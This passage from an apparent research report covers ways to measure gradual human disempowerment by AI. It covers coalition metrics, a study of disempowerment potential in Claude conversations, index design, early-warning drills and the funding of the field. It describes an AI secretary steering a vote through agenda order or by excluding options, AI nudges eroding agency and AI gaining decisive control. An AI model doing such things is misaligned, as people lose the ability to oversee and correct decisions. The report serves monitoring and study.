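- the composition of minimal coalitions, meaning how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems.

They also describe three pathways by which people lose influence. In *human disenfranchisement*, fewer people have a role in decisions. In *AI enfranchisement*, AI systems gain decision-making power and join the groups that decide. In *AI agenda control*, AI systems shape which alternatives reach the people who choose. In the formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, and nobody outside it can affect anything.

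A hypothetical example, not taken from the report, shows how the metrics behave. A city's planning committee has five members and decides by majority, so any three members form a minimal coalition, giving ten in total. The city then replaces the members with AI systems one at a time.

| Seats held by AI | Seats held by people | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
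| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With two AI members, people still hold three of the five votes, but they can pass something without an AI member's support only if all three agree. If one person disagrees with the other two and both AI members side with that person, the other two lose. With three AI members, people can no longer pass or block anything without AI votes.

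The table shows one way of measuring composition, the third metric, but another way gives a different impression. The average share of people in a minimal coalition falls from 100 to 80, 60 and then 40 percent, exactly matching their share of the seats. The number of all-human coalitions falls fastest at the start, from ten to four when the first person is replaced. That count is a good early warning, but it may be too sensitive, since four people who mostly agree can easily outvote a single AI member.

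The second metric doesn't change here, because a minimal coalition always has three members. It changes in opposite directions under the first two pathways. If two people leave and nobody replaces them, any two of the remaining three can decide, so the size falls from three to two. If the city keeps all five people and adds two AI members, a majority takes four votes, so the size rises to four. Only five of the 35 minimal coalitions are then all-human. An auditor who tracked only size could mistake this increase for a wider sharing of power.

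Even with three AI members, the committee hasn't formally reached the end state, because nine of the ten minimal coalitions still include a person. But if the three AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike, the two people never affect the result, and in practice only one coalition is left. An auditor therefore needs to know how closely the AI members' votes are correlated as well as how many seats they hold. Three generals who always vote together would also meet the formal definition of the end state, so only the composition metric distinguishes gradual disempowerment from a junta.

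Agenda control is the hardest pathway to see in such a table, since an AI system can steer a committee on which it has no vote. Suppose five people must choose between housing, a park and a school for an empty site. Two of them rank housing first, then the park, then the school. Two rank the park first, then the school, then housing. The fifth ranks the school first, then housing, then the park. In votes between two options at a time, housing beats the park by three to two, the park beats the school by four to one, and the school beats housing by three to two. The order of voting therefore decides the result. An AI secretary can get the school chosen by putting housing against the park first, since housing wins that vote and then loses to the school. It can get housing chosen by starting with the park against the school, since the park wins and then loses to housing.

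If the auditor looks only at the votes, all ten minimal coalitions are entirely human. The remedy is to treat setting the agenda as a separate decision, controlled by a coalition with a single AI member. This is harder when the AI drops options altogether. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux points out that people wouldn't know about the options an AI had excluded.

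Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic governance, the military and critical infrastructure. Such a rule needs careful wording. If the city raised the number of votes required on the planning committee, which has three AI members and two people, from three to four, every decisive coalition would include at least one person. The two people together could block anything, but they still couldn't pass anything by themselves. A rule that guarantees people a veto may therefore leave them unable to reverse a bad policy already in place.

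### People who always approve

Formal membership of a coalition can overstate human influence. Of the three people left on the planning committee, one might approve whatever the AI members recommend without reading it. The table would still list one all-human coalition, but the AI members could rely on that person's vote and would already control the committee. An auditor could represent this in the model by reclassifying the seat, but would need evidence from outside the model.

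The model can also err in the other direction. A disabled resident might send an AI system to the committee with firm instructions and check afterwards that it followed them. A count of human seats would record a loss, even though the resident has more say than before. Whether someone counts a loyal AI's vote as its owner's depends on whether they accept Davidson's argument that loyal AI would protect its owner's influence.

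In the implicit alignment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, workers influence the finance minister without having a seat at any meeting. Coalitions are a good way to describe a parliament or a loan committee, but a poor way to describe a labour market or a change in taste. Moon and Boudreaux say that *agency erosion* is measurable "across domains". This is plausible wherever written rules specify who decides, but much less so elsewhere.

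An obvious way to check whether people really review AI decisions is to measure how often they overrule them, which Boudreaux lists among the trends to watch. But a low rate is ambiguous, because a benefits officer who overrules ten of 1,000 recommendations may have caught every mistake or missed ninety others. The post on measuring disempowerment suggests telling these cases apart by slipping in examples that the reviewer ought to reject. An officer who catches 45 of 50 planted errors is really reviewing the recommendations, while one who catches only two is leaving the decisions to the AI.

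One commenter on the post thought this test would catch many failures but miss those caused by institutions. An officer may notice the error and keep quiet for fear of liability, or report it to a department that takes months to respond. A fuller test would follow each planted error until somebody corrected the decision.

People may also drift into approval without anyone telling them to. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) simulated a person choosing among several actions while an AI identified the most valuable one and nudged the person slightly towards it. The nudges led to a loss of agency. An AI that wasn't allowed to push the value of other options below a fixed floor preserved the person's range of action. The result depends heavily on how the simulation represents a nudge, so it shows a possible mechanism but not how often it occurs. Auditors could look for this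 mechanism by checking whether the variety of decisions shrinks after an office starts using AI advice.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Records of real conversations with AI assistants provide evidence on a much larger scale, but about a narrower subject. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?*. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two are Douglas and Duvenaud.

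They study *situational disempowerment*, in which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking jobs above nature when they don't really believe that, or draft a public comment for them that misstates their position.

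A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the team mostly measured the *potential* for these harms. They compare it to a visit to the doctor, who controls both the prescription and much of what the patient understands about the illness. This creates the potential for harm even if the doctor behaves perfectly. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic gives the following rates for severe cases.

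| Type of potential | What a severe case involves | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms delusions or makes things up | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those on society and culture and on health, and below 1 percent of those on software development, which made up around 40 percent of all use.

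Some conversations showed signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and in 0.018 percent they appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent romantic messages drafted by the assistant and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice don't always tell the chatbot.

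The rates of severe cases could also be too high. Over 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rater's, but on a four-level scale, that counts a "severe" rating as close enough when the human chose "moderate". Such errors distort the rates of rare events most. If the model wrongly rated just one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe for reality distortion, those errors would account for about two thirds of the cases it reported. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise. The conversations also came from one company's product, and the team looked at each one in isolation, so they would miss a user who relied on Claude a little more every week.

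To measure the trend, the team used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released new models. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift in what people talked about can't explain all of the increase. The team couldn't settle on a cause, but a change in who gives ratings might explain it. For example, if 5 of every 100 rated conversations are worrying and 50 are complaints about failed tasks, halving the complaints would raise the worrying share to 6.7 percent with no increase in the number of worrying conversations.

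Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got an above-average share of thumbs up for all three types. Ratings stayed above average even when users had visibly taken on false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings fell well below average only when users had judged or acted against their own values, and the researchers often identified these cases by the users' expressions of regret. User ratings are therefore a poor warning signal, even for harm to the users who give them.

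The team also tested a *preference model*, a program that scores answers during training so that the assistant learns to give better ones. On 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers did not much change how often the answer was disempowering. Training on ordinary preferences therefore seems unlikely to remove the problem by itself.

None of this measures a society's loss of influence, and Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. By their definition, a prisoner who understands the situation and acts on his or her own values can be fully empowered within it. If a government ignored its citizens, but they were well informed and sincere, none of their conversations would be worrying. Conversely, a million people might take bad advice about their partners while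 their votes and work counted as much as before.

Individual harms can add up to a collective one if they push many people in the same direction. If the views of ten million voters are distorted at random, the distortions will largely cancel out, but a small push in the same direction could decide an election. The study counts how many conversations carry a risk, but doesn't test whether they push people the same way. The researchers suggest that individual harms could also add up through work. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win business while their output reflects their members' values less and less, culture and the economy could drift even though a person signs off every piece of work.

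### An index and its value judgements

In August 2025 Duvenaud told Wiblin that his co-author Deger Turan, the head of Metaculus, was among those "trying to make the Gradual Disempowerment Index", a single measure of how much influence people are losing. Nobody appears to have published one. In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, which covered how fast society adopts AI, readiness for AGI in 2030, and threats to democracy in the United States.

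Turan's platform might build the missing index in the same way as the democracy index. According to *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the democracy index combines 153 forecasting questions, such as whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026. Forecasters put the chance of that at 3.5 percent. The index rises when such probabilities rise. Anyone can see the questions, and using many forecasters reduces the effect of any one expert's bias.

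A disempowerment index of this kind could give early warning because it would record what forecasters expect as well as what has already happened. But it would work only for changes that can be framed as a question with a clear answer, such as whether a government will appoint an AI minister, which Albania has already done. It would miss changes that have no clear date or public announcement. For example, officials in an ordinary ministry might stop disagreeing with their software, which may matter more than the appointment of an AI minister.

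RAD Labs, a project on human control over decisions made with AI, plans a risk score much like the one AHA Labs proposes. For each kind of decision, it would combine how often AI gets things wrong, how far AI encourages people to give up control, and how often people do so. A single score can hide the most important difference, which is whether the risk comes mainly from AI's errors or from people's reliance on it. If AI errs in 2 percent of cases and people fail to check 90 percent of the time, 1.8 percent of decisions are unchecked errors. The result is the same if AI errs in 18 percent of cases and people fail to check 10 percent of the time, but in the first case people may no longer be able to do without the AI.

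Development researchers have struggled for decades with the same problem when measuring whether their programmes empower women. *Organising Concepts of 'Women's Empowerment' for Measurement* (Gram, Morrison and Skordis-Worrall, 2018) argues that researchers can't decide what to measure without making value judgements. In its example, a newly married couple in Nepal wants a child, and the wife would like to finish university and get a job but worries about having enough time for the child. The husband proposes that she give up her studies and stay at home. One observer sees disempowerment, because her future income would depend on him. Another sees support, because she would no longer have two heavy burdens at once. Averaging the two observers' scores makes no sense, because their reasons contradict each other.

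If an elderly man lets a trustworthy AI run his finances and choose how he votes, it is hard to tell whether he is empowered. He no longer does work he found exhausting, but he depends entirely on something he can't check. Gram and colleagues describe five choices involved in any measure of empowerment, and several apply to him. One is whether people must act for themselves or can be empowered through others who act for them. Another is whether to accept his own view of his interests or an expert's.

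Whether to measure the power of individuals or of groups matters most for a society-wide index. Gram and colleagues cite a policy that reserves 1 percent of civil service jobs for local women, which gives each woman a chance at a job but gives women as a group almost nothing. In the same way, AI assistants might help every citizen deal with the tax office while citizens collectively lost the power to change tax policy. Groups can also gain power by restricting their members. Some microcredit groups achieve high repayment through shaming and peer pressure, so they succeed partly at their members' expense. A law banning AI from certain jobs would similarly restrict individual employers and customers to protect people's collective leverage.

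Changing the weights can reverse a ranking even when everyone accepts the components, and no data can determine which weighting is right. If country A scores 80 for citizens' power over policy and 40 for their satisfaction, and country B scores 40 and 90, B leads by 65 to 60 with equal weights. If power counts twice as much as satisfaction, A leads by about 67 to 57.

Judgements about authenticity are especially easily swayed by the judge's own values. Gram and colleagues report an experiment in which American students read about a devout Christian with repressed homosexual impulses. Conservative students located his "true self" in his faith, and liberal students in his impulses. Any person or AI model that rates conversations for inauthentic values is prone to the same bias. The prisoner example also has a precedent in this literature. Isaiah Berlin objected that a definition of freedom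 based on inner values could count someone in an isolation cell as free.

Gram and colleagues recommend choosing one primary measure, stating the assumptions behind it, and using other measures to test how much the conclusions depend on those assumptions. For gradual disempowerment, the primary measure would have to concern collective power over outcomes, because the argument is that people will lose this power. Satisfaction and individual autonomy would still be useful checks, but an index combining all three could stay flat even if collective power collapsed.

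### Jobs as a stand-in

Labour statistics avoid some of these disputes, and governments already collect them. They are also relevant to the argument because implicit alignment depends partly on people's work. But it is still hard to tell from them even whether AI is reducing employment. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. Statistics Canada reported in November that it had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

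Both findings can be true, because a gap can open for young people in a few occupations without showing up in a country's overall hiring, and the two countries may differ. Forecasts are also uncertain. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Turan (2026) discuss Metaculus forecasts of a possible fall in overall employment by 2035, which differ strikingly from official American projections.

On its own, even a clear fall in employment would be weak evidence of lost influence, since people can lose either their jobs or their influence without losing the other. Employment figures also can't show whether an employer would be affected if a worker stopped coming to work.

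Two other figures, the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on wages and the amount of output that stops during a strike, would come closer to the mechanism. If a walkout by half the dockers used to close a port and now delays a few ships, the dockers have lost leverage, whatever their wages and numbers. Strikes happen at irregular intervals and for many reasons, so researchers would need to compare similar ones over many years. Both figures also measure a cause of influence rather than influence itself, and the case of Norway shows that one can exist without the other.

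### Warnings that come early enough

A warning about the loss of human influence is useful only if people can still act on it. Boudreaux gives three reasons why such a loss might become irreversible. AI systems in control would have to choose to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from every institution that relied on it would be costly and complicated. He recommends watching trends over time, because thousands of reasonable decisions to delegate can together leave no person deciding anything. He suggests tracking how often people overrule AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of task each AI system has authority over.

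The time people spend on a decision is probably the easiest of these to measure. If a judge's average time on a bail recommendation falls from twenty minutes to forty seconds, the judge can't be reading the file. The scope of an AI system's authority is usually written down in contracts and regulations, so auditors can check it before anyone has lost a skill. Time and scope can both change for innocent reasons, such as clearer files or a merger of two departments, so a change in either is better treated as a reason to run a test with planted errors than as proof of a loss.

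Skills can decline while performance is at its best. In an economic model described by MIT, accurate AI gives individuals less reason to learn for themselves, and their learning maintains the general knowledge that everyone shares. In the model, moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI does more harm than good, and general knowledge has a critical threshold. These results come from a model, not from observing a real profession. If the model is right, error rates will not reveal the loss of knowledge, because they will keep improving as it happens. The number of trainees who can still do the work unaided would be a better indicator.

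The most direct evidence of human influence would come from testing whether people can still do the work without AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and procedures. An agency could switch off its AI for a day each year and record how many cases its staff handle and how many they get wrong. Such a drill would measure the ability to recover, which surveys and vote counts can't. In June 2026, RAND was working on "agency audits" to assess how a new AI model might affect human decision-making, and these could include drills. A successful drill in one agency wouldn't show that a whole country could do the same at once, because the agencies might all be relying on the same few experts.

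The alarm also has to allow for response time. Suppose a benefits agency needs 40 trained people to operate without AI, loses ten a year and takes three years to train a replacement. Thirty more will leave before the first recruits are ready, so the alarm has to sound when 70 remain. At that point the agency appears to have far more staff than it needs, and a finance ministry would be tempted to cut them. If the people who leave also do the training, even 70 may be too few.

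## Who pays for the work

Many of the people who study gradual disempowerment depend on donations. The Prague group's income is the easiest to trace because one of its funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, publishes the grants it recommends.

The fund mainly collects applications, recruits independent evaluators and uses their judgements to recommend grants, which the donors then pay. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Andrew Critch established the fund with Tallinn's support and helped design its process. His 2023 taxonomy of AI risks included diffusion of responsibility, which is related to gradual disempowerment.

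### Five grants to the Prague group

| Round | Recommended for ACS | Size of the round | ACS's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, first half | $425,000 | $8.1 million | 5.3% |
| 2023, second half | $243,500 | $18.8 million | 1.3% |
| 2024 | $64,000 | $19.0 million | 0.3% |
| 2025 | $706,000 | $34.3 million | 2.1% |
| 2026 | $1,580,000 | $63.6 million | 2.5% |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022) recommended the first of these grants more than two years before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. The 2023 figure combines two amounts listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023): $12,000 that it recommended itself and $231,500 from Lightspeed Grants, a parallel process in which Tallinn was also the largest donor. Lightspeed settled its amounts first, and the fund took them into account to avoid giving anyone too much. The $12,000 was therefore a top-up and is weak evidence of what the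 evaluators thought of the group.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $18 million in the two rounds of 2022, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. The group's $425,000 was 2.4 percent of that total, and its 2026 grant was 2.5 percent of that year's. Most of the increase between those years therefore reflects the fund's growth. That growth cannot by itself explain the rebound from 2024, since the group's grant grew about 25-fold in two years while the round little more than tripled.

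All five grants are for general support, so the group can spend them on experiments with language models, the theory of hierarchical agency or rent. The clearest sign of spending on gradual disempowerment is the fellowship that Kulveit advertised in 2025, one of three posts with salaries between $80,000 and $300,000. One fellow's salary would be between 5 and 19 percent of the 2026 grant. The share spent on gradual disempowerment is probably higher, because Kulveit and Douglas also work on it, but nobody outside the group can calculate the figure.

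### Three evaluators and a matching pledge

The fund calls its method the S-Process, short for "simulation process". For every application, each evaluator estimates how much good each additional dollar would do, which usually falls as the grant grows. The first $200,000 might keep two researchers employed, for example, while the next $200,000 would pay for a conference that matters less. In the 2023 version, software then let the evaluators take turns allocating money to whatever they valued most at that point. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each evaluator and can adjust the final amounts.

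This method favours applicants with one keen supporter. For example, if three evaluators each control $1 million, and one wants to give a group $600,000 while the other two would give it nothing, the group gets the full $600,000, although it would have lost a majority vote. The fund intends this, and warns that its recommendations don't represent the evaluators' average opinion.

The Prague group benefited from this in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists six evaluators in a Main Track and three in each of two specialized tracks, Freedom and Fairness. The Freedom evaluators recommended $689,000 for the group and the Main evaluators recommended $17,000, so at most three people accounted for about 98 percent of the grant. The Fairness evaluators and a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's views recommended nothing.

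Two of those three were Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, and the third chose to stay anonymous. Mowshowitz also wrote the donor guide that gave the group its top rating, so the rating and this grant are not independent endorsements.

"Freedom" is also a loose label, because the track's evaluators could support any eligible applicant. The track asks how to avoid concentrations of authority and how AI can strengthen human freedom, questions that sound close to gradual disempowerment. But the evaluators' largest grant, $1.56 million, went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, best known for warning that misaligned AI will kill everyone. They recommended $14 million in total in 2025, after the fund had planned for $2 million to $4 million. The fund says that evaluators crossed track boundaries so often that the distinctions became "less meaningful".

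There is some evidence that the 2025 paper helped the group get funding. Watson and Mowshowitz were also Freedom evaluators in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and their track recommended only $12,000 for the group that year. In 2025 the track directed about four times as much money overall, but 57 times as much to the group. The paper came out between the two rounds, and Mowshowitz cites it in his guide as a reason for thinking better of the group.

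The paper probably contributed, but the figures don't show how much, because other things changed too. The group was trying to grow and may have asked for more money. It also accepted part of the money as a matching pledge, and the fund's algorithm gave a boost to applicants who did so.

Of the $706,000 grant in 2025, $306,000 depended on other donors. Tallinn pledged to match each dollar they gave by the end of December 2025 with $1.50, so the group had to raise $204,000 elsewhere to collect the full grant. With no outside donations, it would have received $400,000, slightly less than in 2022.

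In 2026 Tallinn offered $730,000 outright and another $228,000 in matching funds, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, added $622,000. The guaranteed total, $1.35 million, is more than three times the previous year's. It would pay about seven people for a year at the middle of the group's advertised salary range, before overheads. Having a second donor makes the group less dependent on Tallinn, though both gave through the same fund. That fund changes its evaluators regularly.

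### The rest of the field on the same list

The 2026 recommendations also include $354,000 for the AI and Democracy Foundation, $312,000 for the AI Objectives Institute, $157,000 for the Meaning Alignment Institute and $16,000 for the Windfall Trust, all of which have some connection to the subject. Another $100,000 is recommended for "GD Research". The initials could stand for gradual disempowerment, but the fund doesn't spell them out.

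Together with the Prague group, these recipients account for about $2.5 million, or 4 percent of the round. They will spend less than that on gradual disempowerment, since each has other work and some would describe their purpose differently.

AHA Labs, which names the risk most plainly in its mission, isn't on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list, and neither is Krueger's nonprofit, Evitable. They may not have applied. The fund requires nonprofits to have charity status or a host organization that has it, which can be hard for a very young project. An applicant also needs an advance, called a Speculation Grant, to be sure of consideration. Over 95 percent of the applications the fund evaluated in past rounds had received one (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026).

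The field is small, so researchers sometimes evaluate their colleagues for funding. Deger Turan, who co-wrote the paper, was a Main Track evaluator in 2024. That year the fund recommended $538,000 for the AI Objectives Institute, with which he was affiliated, though none of it came from his track. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who wrote the accumulative risk scenario, was a Fairness evaluator in 2025. The overlap doesn't seem to have helped the Prague group, as neither evaluator's track recommended anything for it in those years.

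### A funding call for power concentration

Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026) covers a related risk, that a few people gain lasting control. It invited applications from researchers, nonprofits and companies until 2 July. Typical grants were to be $100,000 to $2 million a year, initially for 6 to 18 months. One grant at the top of that range would exceed the total the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for the Prague group in 2026.

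Longview's explanation of the danger overlaps heavily with the 2025 paper. Longview notes that people who wanted to centralize power used to need soldiers, judges and bureaucrats, who could refuse, and that automation removes this protection. The call lists twelve priority areas, from autonomous weapons to surveillance. One of them, "political economy for a changed world", includes the possibility that governments come to live on AI income and stop depending on citizens for revenue, which is nearly the same as the tax argument of Kulveit and colleagues.

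Longview also set strict criteria for proposals. A proposal should address a specific mechanism by which AI could concentrate power, or a defence against it, rather than AI safety or inequality in general. It needs a credible account of how the work would help. The work should produce something useful within months and do more than "marginally advance the literature or have meetings".

Applied to the projects described in earlier sections, those tests would probably give the following results.

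| Project | Would a few people gain control? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Compare wage taxes with public services in forty countries | Possibly, if rulers stop needing taxpayers | Fits political economy |
| Count who can settle decisions in ministries that use AI | Sometimes | Fits oversight of AI in government |
| Test whether AI buyers favour AI sellers | Not by itself | Fails on focus |
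| Study belief loops between chatbots and users | Not by itself | Fails on focus |
| Score how far individuals rely on AI | No | Fails on focus |
| Develop a theory of hierarchical agency | Unclear | Fails on speed |

The forty-country study is the best fit because it tests one mechanism, uses existing data, and could produce a result within a year. The applicants would still have to explain how the study would reduce the danger, perhaps by identifying the constitutional rules under which governments kept serving people whose taxes they no longer needed.

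The study of ministries could qualify for Longview's funding, but with a different emphasis. Longview would mainly want to know how few people can settle a decision, because a small number could mean that a small group is in control. A researcher worried about gradual disempowerment would first look at how many of the deciders are human. One audit could collect both figures. But if forty AI systems and no humans settled everything in a ministry, the researcher would be worried, while Longview would be worried only if someone controlled the systems.

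Small changes to a question can also decide whether it qualifies. If AI purchasing agents favour AI-written advertisements, human sellers lose but no particular person or group gains. An experiment on these agents would fall under Longview's heading of secret loyalties if a company had secretly trained them to favour firms its chief executive owns. Research on chatbots and belief might qualify if it produced a test of whether models give balanced information, since the call covers tools that inform citizens.

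This gives applicants a reason to add a culprit to their proposals. A historian who studies how officials slowly stop questioning their software can strengthen an application by asking how a would-be dictator might exploit that. The question is a good one, and Davidson would say it is the more important one. But if enough researchers do this, few will be left to study the case in which nobody benefits, which distinguishes gradual disempowerment from a deliberate power grab.

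Longview's interest in quick results causes a milder version of the same problem. It thinks hard-to-reverse steps could come within five years, so asking for results in months is reasonable, but the Prague group's theory was still unfinished after more than two years. General support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund can sustain a project that slow, while a call with a deadline and a 300-word proposal probably can't.

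Some of Longview's money could still help the field. The call also offered career funding, typically for about three months, for people such as economists interested in taxation and "resource-curse dynamics", and professors who need time away from teaching. The Prague group and the post-AGI workshops have had trouble attracting such people. Although Longview is impatient with meetings, it would also consider funding workshops if they brought more people into work on power concentration.

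### Other programmes

The largest of the other programmes is the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund for alignment research from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. OpenAI supplies £5.6 million. The institute also lists as backers Anthropic, Microsoft and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Nora Ammann worked when she co-wrote the 2025 paper. The first round received more than 800 applications, of which 60 won grants.

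The project's subject is the alignment of AI systems, which Kulveit and colleagues consider insufficient. An applicant could present "ecosystem alignment" as alignment research, and reviewers might agree, but it would be harder to persuade them that a study of oil revenue and voting rights qualifies.

Other funding calls overlap with the subject. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, office space and computing power at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and warns that AI could centralize talent and decision-making. It prioritizes projects that build on AI and want to work at a hub, so it suits a team making tools for human oversight better than a political scientist doing archival research. The Future of Life Institute, an AI risk nonprofit, helped fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund's late 2023 round but gave nothing to the Prague group.

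Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) is a narrow funding call for work on how countries other than the United States and China can stay relevant as AI develops. The foundation and its partner expected to give about $10 million. Much of the call is about building and using leverage, which is close to the concern of Kulveit and colleagues but applied to countries instead of citizens.

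The most unusual option is a Survival and Flourishing Fund round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with an estimated $2 million to $4 million. The fund starts from the same problem as the 2025 paper, that AI outperforms people and replaces them. It proposes to improve people, especially their intelligence, so that they can keep up. If this worked, it would address the cause of the problem, because institutions would still need human work. But biological enhancement would have to arrive quickly and reach most people, while software improves every few months. The round funds research on enhancement technologies and their ethics, so it wouldn't pay for a study of courts or taxes.

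### No category of its own

None of these programmes names gradual disempowerment as its subject. In 2026, power concentration and middle powers each had a named funding call with published criteria and a deadline, while people working on gradual disempowerment apply under freedom, alignment, political economy or general support. Outside classifications of the funding don't list gradual disempowerment separately either. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts roughly $29 million of that year's $34 million under AI, including the Prague group's grant, and mentions fertility, longevity and memetics among the smaller causes.

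General grants have suited the Prague group fairly well, because it doesn't have to justify its more abstract theory project by project. They suit newcomers less, because newcomers have no track record for an evaluator to trust and no call for proposals that covers their work. General grants also mean that nobody can tell whether spending on gradual disempowerment is rising. If the Prague group doubled its budget, the grant lists would not show whether the increase went to gradual disempowerment or to AI psychology.

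A dedicated funding call wouldn't have to be large. At the middle of the Prague group's salary range, $1 million a year would pay for about five researchers. That is less than 2 percent of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round.

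## Whether a diffuse risk can have an owner

An *owner* of a risk is a body with lasting responsibility for it in at least one of four roles: maintaining the research agenda, watching indicators, holding a budget, or having authority to act. A dedicated funding call would give gradual disempowerment a budget, but somebody would still have to fill the other three roles.

In a river town, for example, a university hydrologist decides which questions about floods are worth studying, the weather service reads the gauges, a regional fund pays for flood walls, and the mayor can order an evacuation. Each owns the flood risk in one sense. The town doesn't need one person to do all four jobs, but it is in danger if the weather service can't reach the mayor.

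The research agenda is the part of gradual disempowerment that comes closest to having an owner. Douglas has published a list of projects, and he, Duvenaud and others choose the themes of the workshops. But they do this voluntarily and could move on to another subject next year. That fits the San Diego participant's remark that these questions aren't anyone's job.

### The case against any owner

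Someone who thinks the risk can't have an owner could argue as follows.

1. The causes lie in millions of separate choices by firms, officials, voters and consumers.
2. No agreed measure would show whether an owner was succeeding.
3. No single body can change the incentives behind those choices.
4. An owner would therefore be responsible for the outcome without having power over it.

The first premise is true but rules out very little. Road deaths also result from millions of separate choices, and governments still have agencies that count the deaths, pay for crash barriers and set speed limits. Dispersed causes make monitoring more work, because the monitor has to sample many offices and firms. They also make authority harder to target, because a regulator has to write rules for everyone instead of stopping one culprit. They hardly affect research and funding.

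The lack of an agreed measure is more serious, but how serious depends on the job. For whoever keeps the research agenda, developing a measure is the first task. A watcher can follow several imperfect indicators, such as RAND's counts of who can settle a decision, but will find it hard to say when they justify an alarm. A funder can judge whether a study answered its question without knowing whether society has become more or less empowered. But an agency that wanted to ban a bank's lending software would have to persuade a court that the ban protected something, and it would have no good answer when the bank's lawyers asked how much the ban protected.

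The third premise mostly concerns authority. Suppose an insurer can save $10 million a year by automating its claims department. A foundation with $1 million can't pay the insurer enough to keep its staff. A government could fine the insurer $12 million to deter it, but a rival in another country would still save the $10 million. A national authority can therefore change incentives at home, so the premise holds only for competition across borders.

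Governments have sometimes solved even that problem. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, nearly every country agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and manufacturers could switch to substitutes at a bearable cost. In comments on the paper, Duvenaud says the main question is how much coordination would cost. If avoiding a race to the bottom is cheap, he thinks people might be fine, but if it is expensive, they might knowingly let it happen. Giving up AI labour that costs a tenth as much as human labour would probably be far more expensive than giving up a refrigerant.

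The argument is therefore only a partial objection to giving a diffuse risk an owner with authority, and it is no objection to having people monitor the risk. Nobody blames the people who read river gauges for a flood if they read them correctly and told the mayor.

### Passing the problem to the next specialist

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (February 2025), Kulveit describes trying to explain the risk to people over about a year and a half. He calls one recurring reaction a shell game, after the street swindle in which the pea is always under another cup. When he says that automation could strip people of economic power, his listeners reply that the state will redistribute. When he says that a state may lose interest in people whose work and taxes it doesn't need, they appeal to democratic culture. When he says that culture might drift too, they suggest that perhaps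 the economy or the government has a solution.

Each reply is reasonable on its own, but a falling need for people weakens the economy, the state and culture alike, so they are not independent defences. Suppose each has a 30 percent chance of failing to protect people. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 2.7 percent. If one cause makes them fail together, the chance is close to 30 percent. An economist who relies on the state and a political scientist who relies on the economy may both believe the lower figure applies.

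Kulveit noticed this most among people who work on one of the three. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* described it as a general fallacy in which each specialist assumes the solution lies in a system they understand less well. If that is right, giving each specialist a share of the problem won't be enough, because nobody will have the job of checking whether the shares cover the whole problem.

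Some alignment researchers told Kulveit that either well-aligned AI will solve the problem later or humanity is doomed anyway. He accepts that better thinking might solve it. But he repeats the paper's point that AI will mostly serve institutions, and adds that by the time the smartest AI arrives, weaker AI will already have made people matter less inside those institutions.

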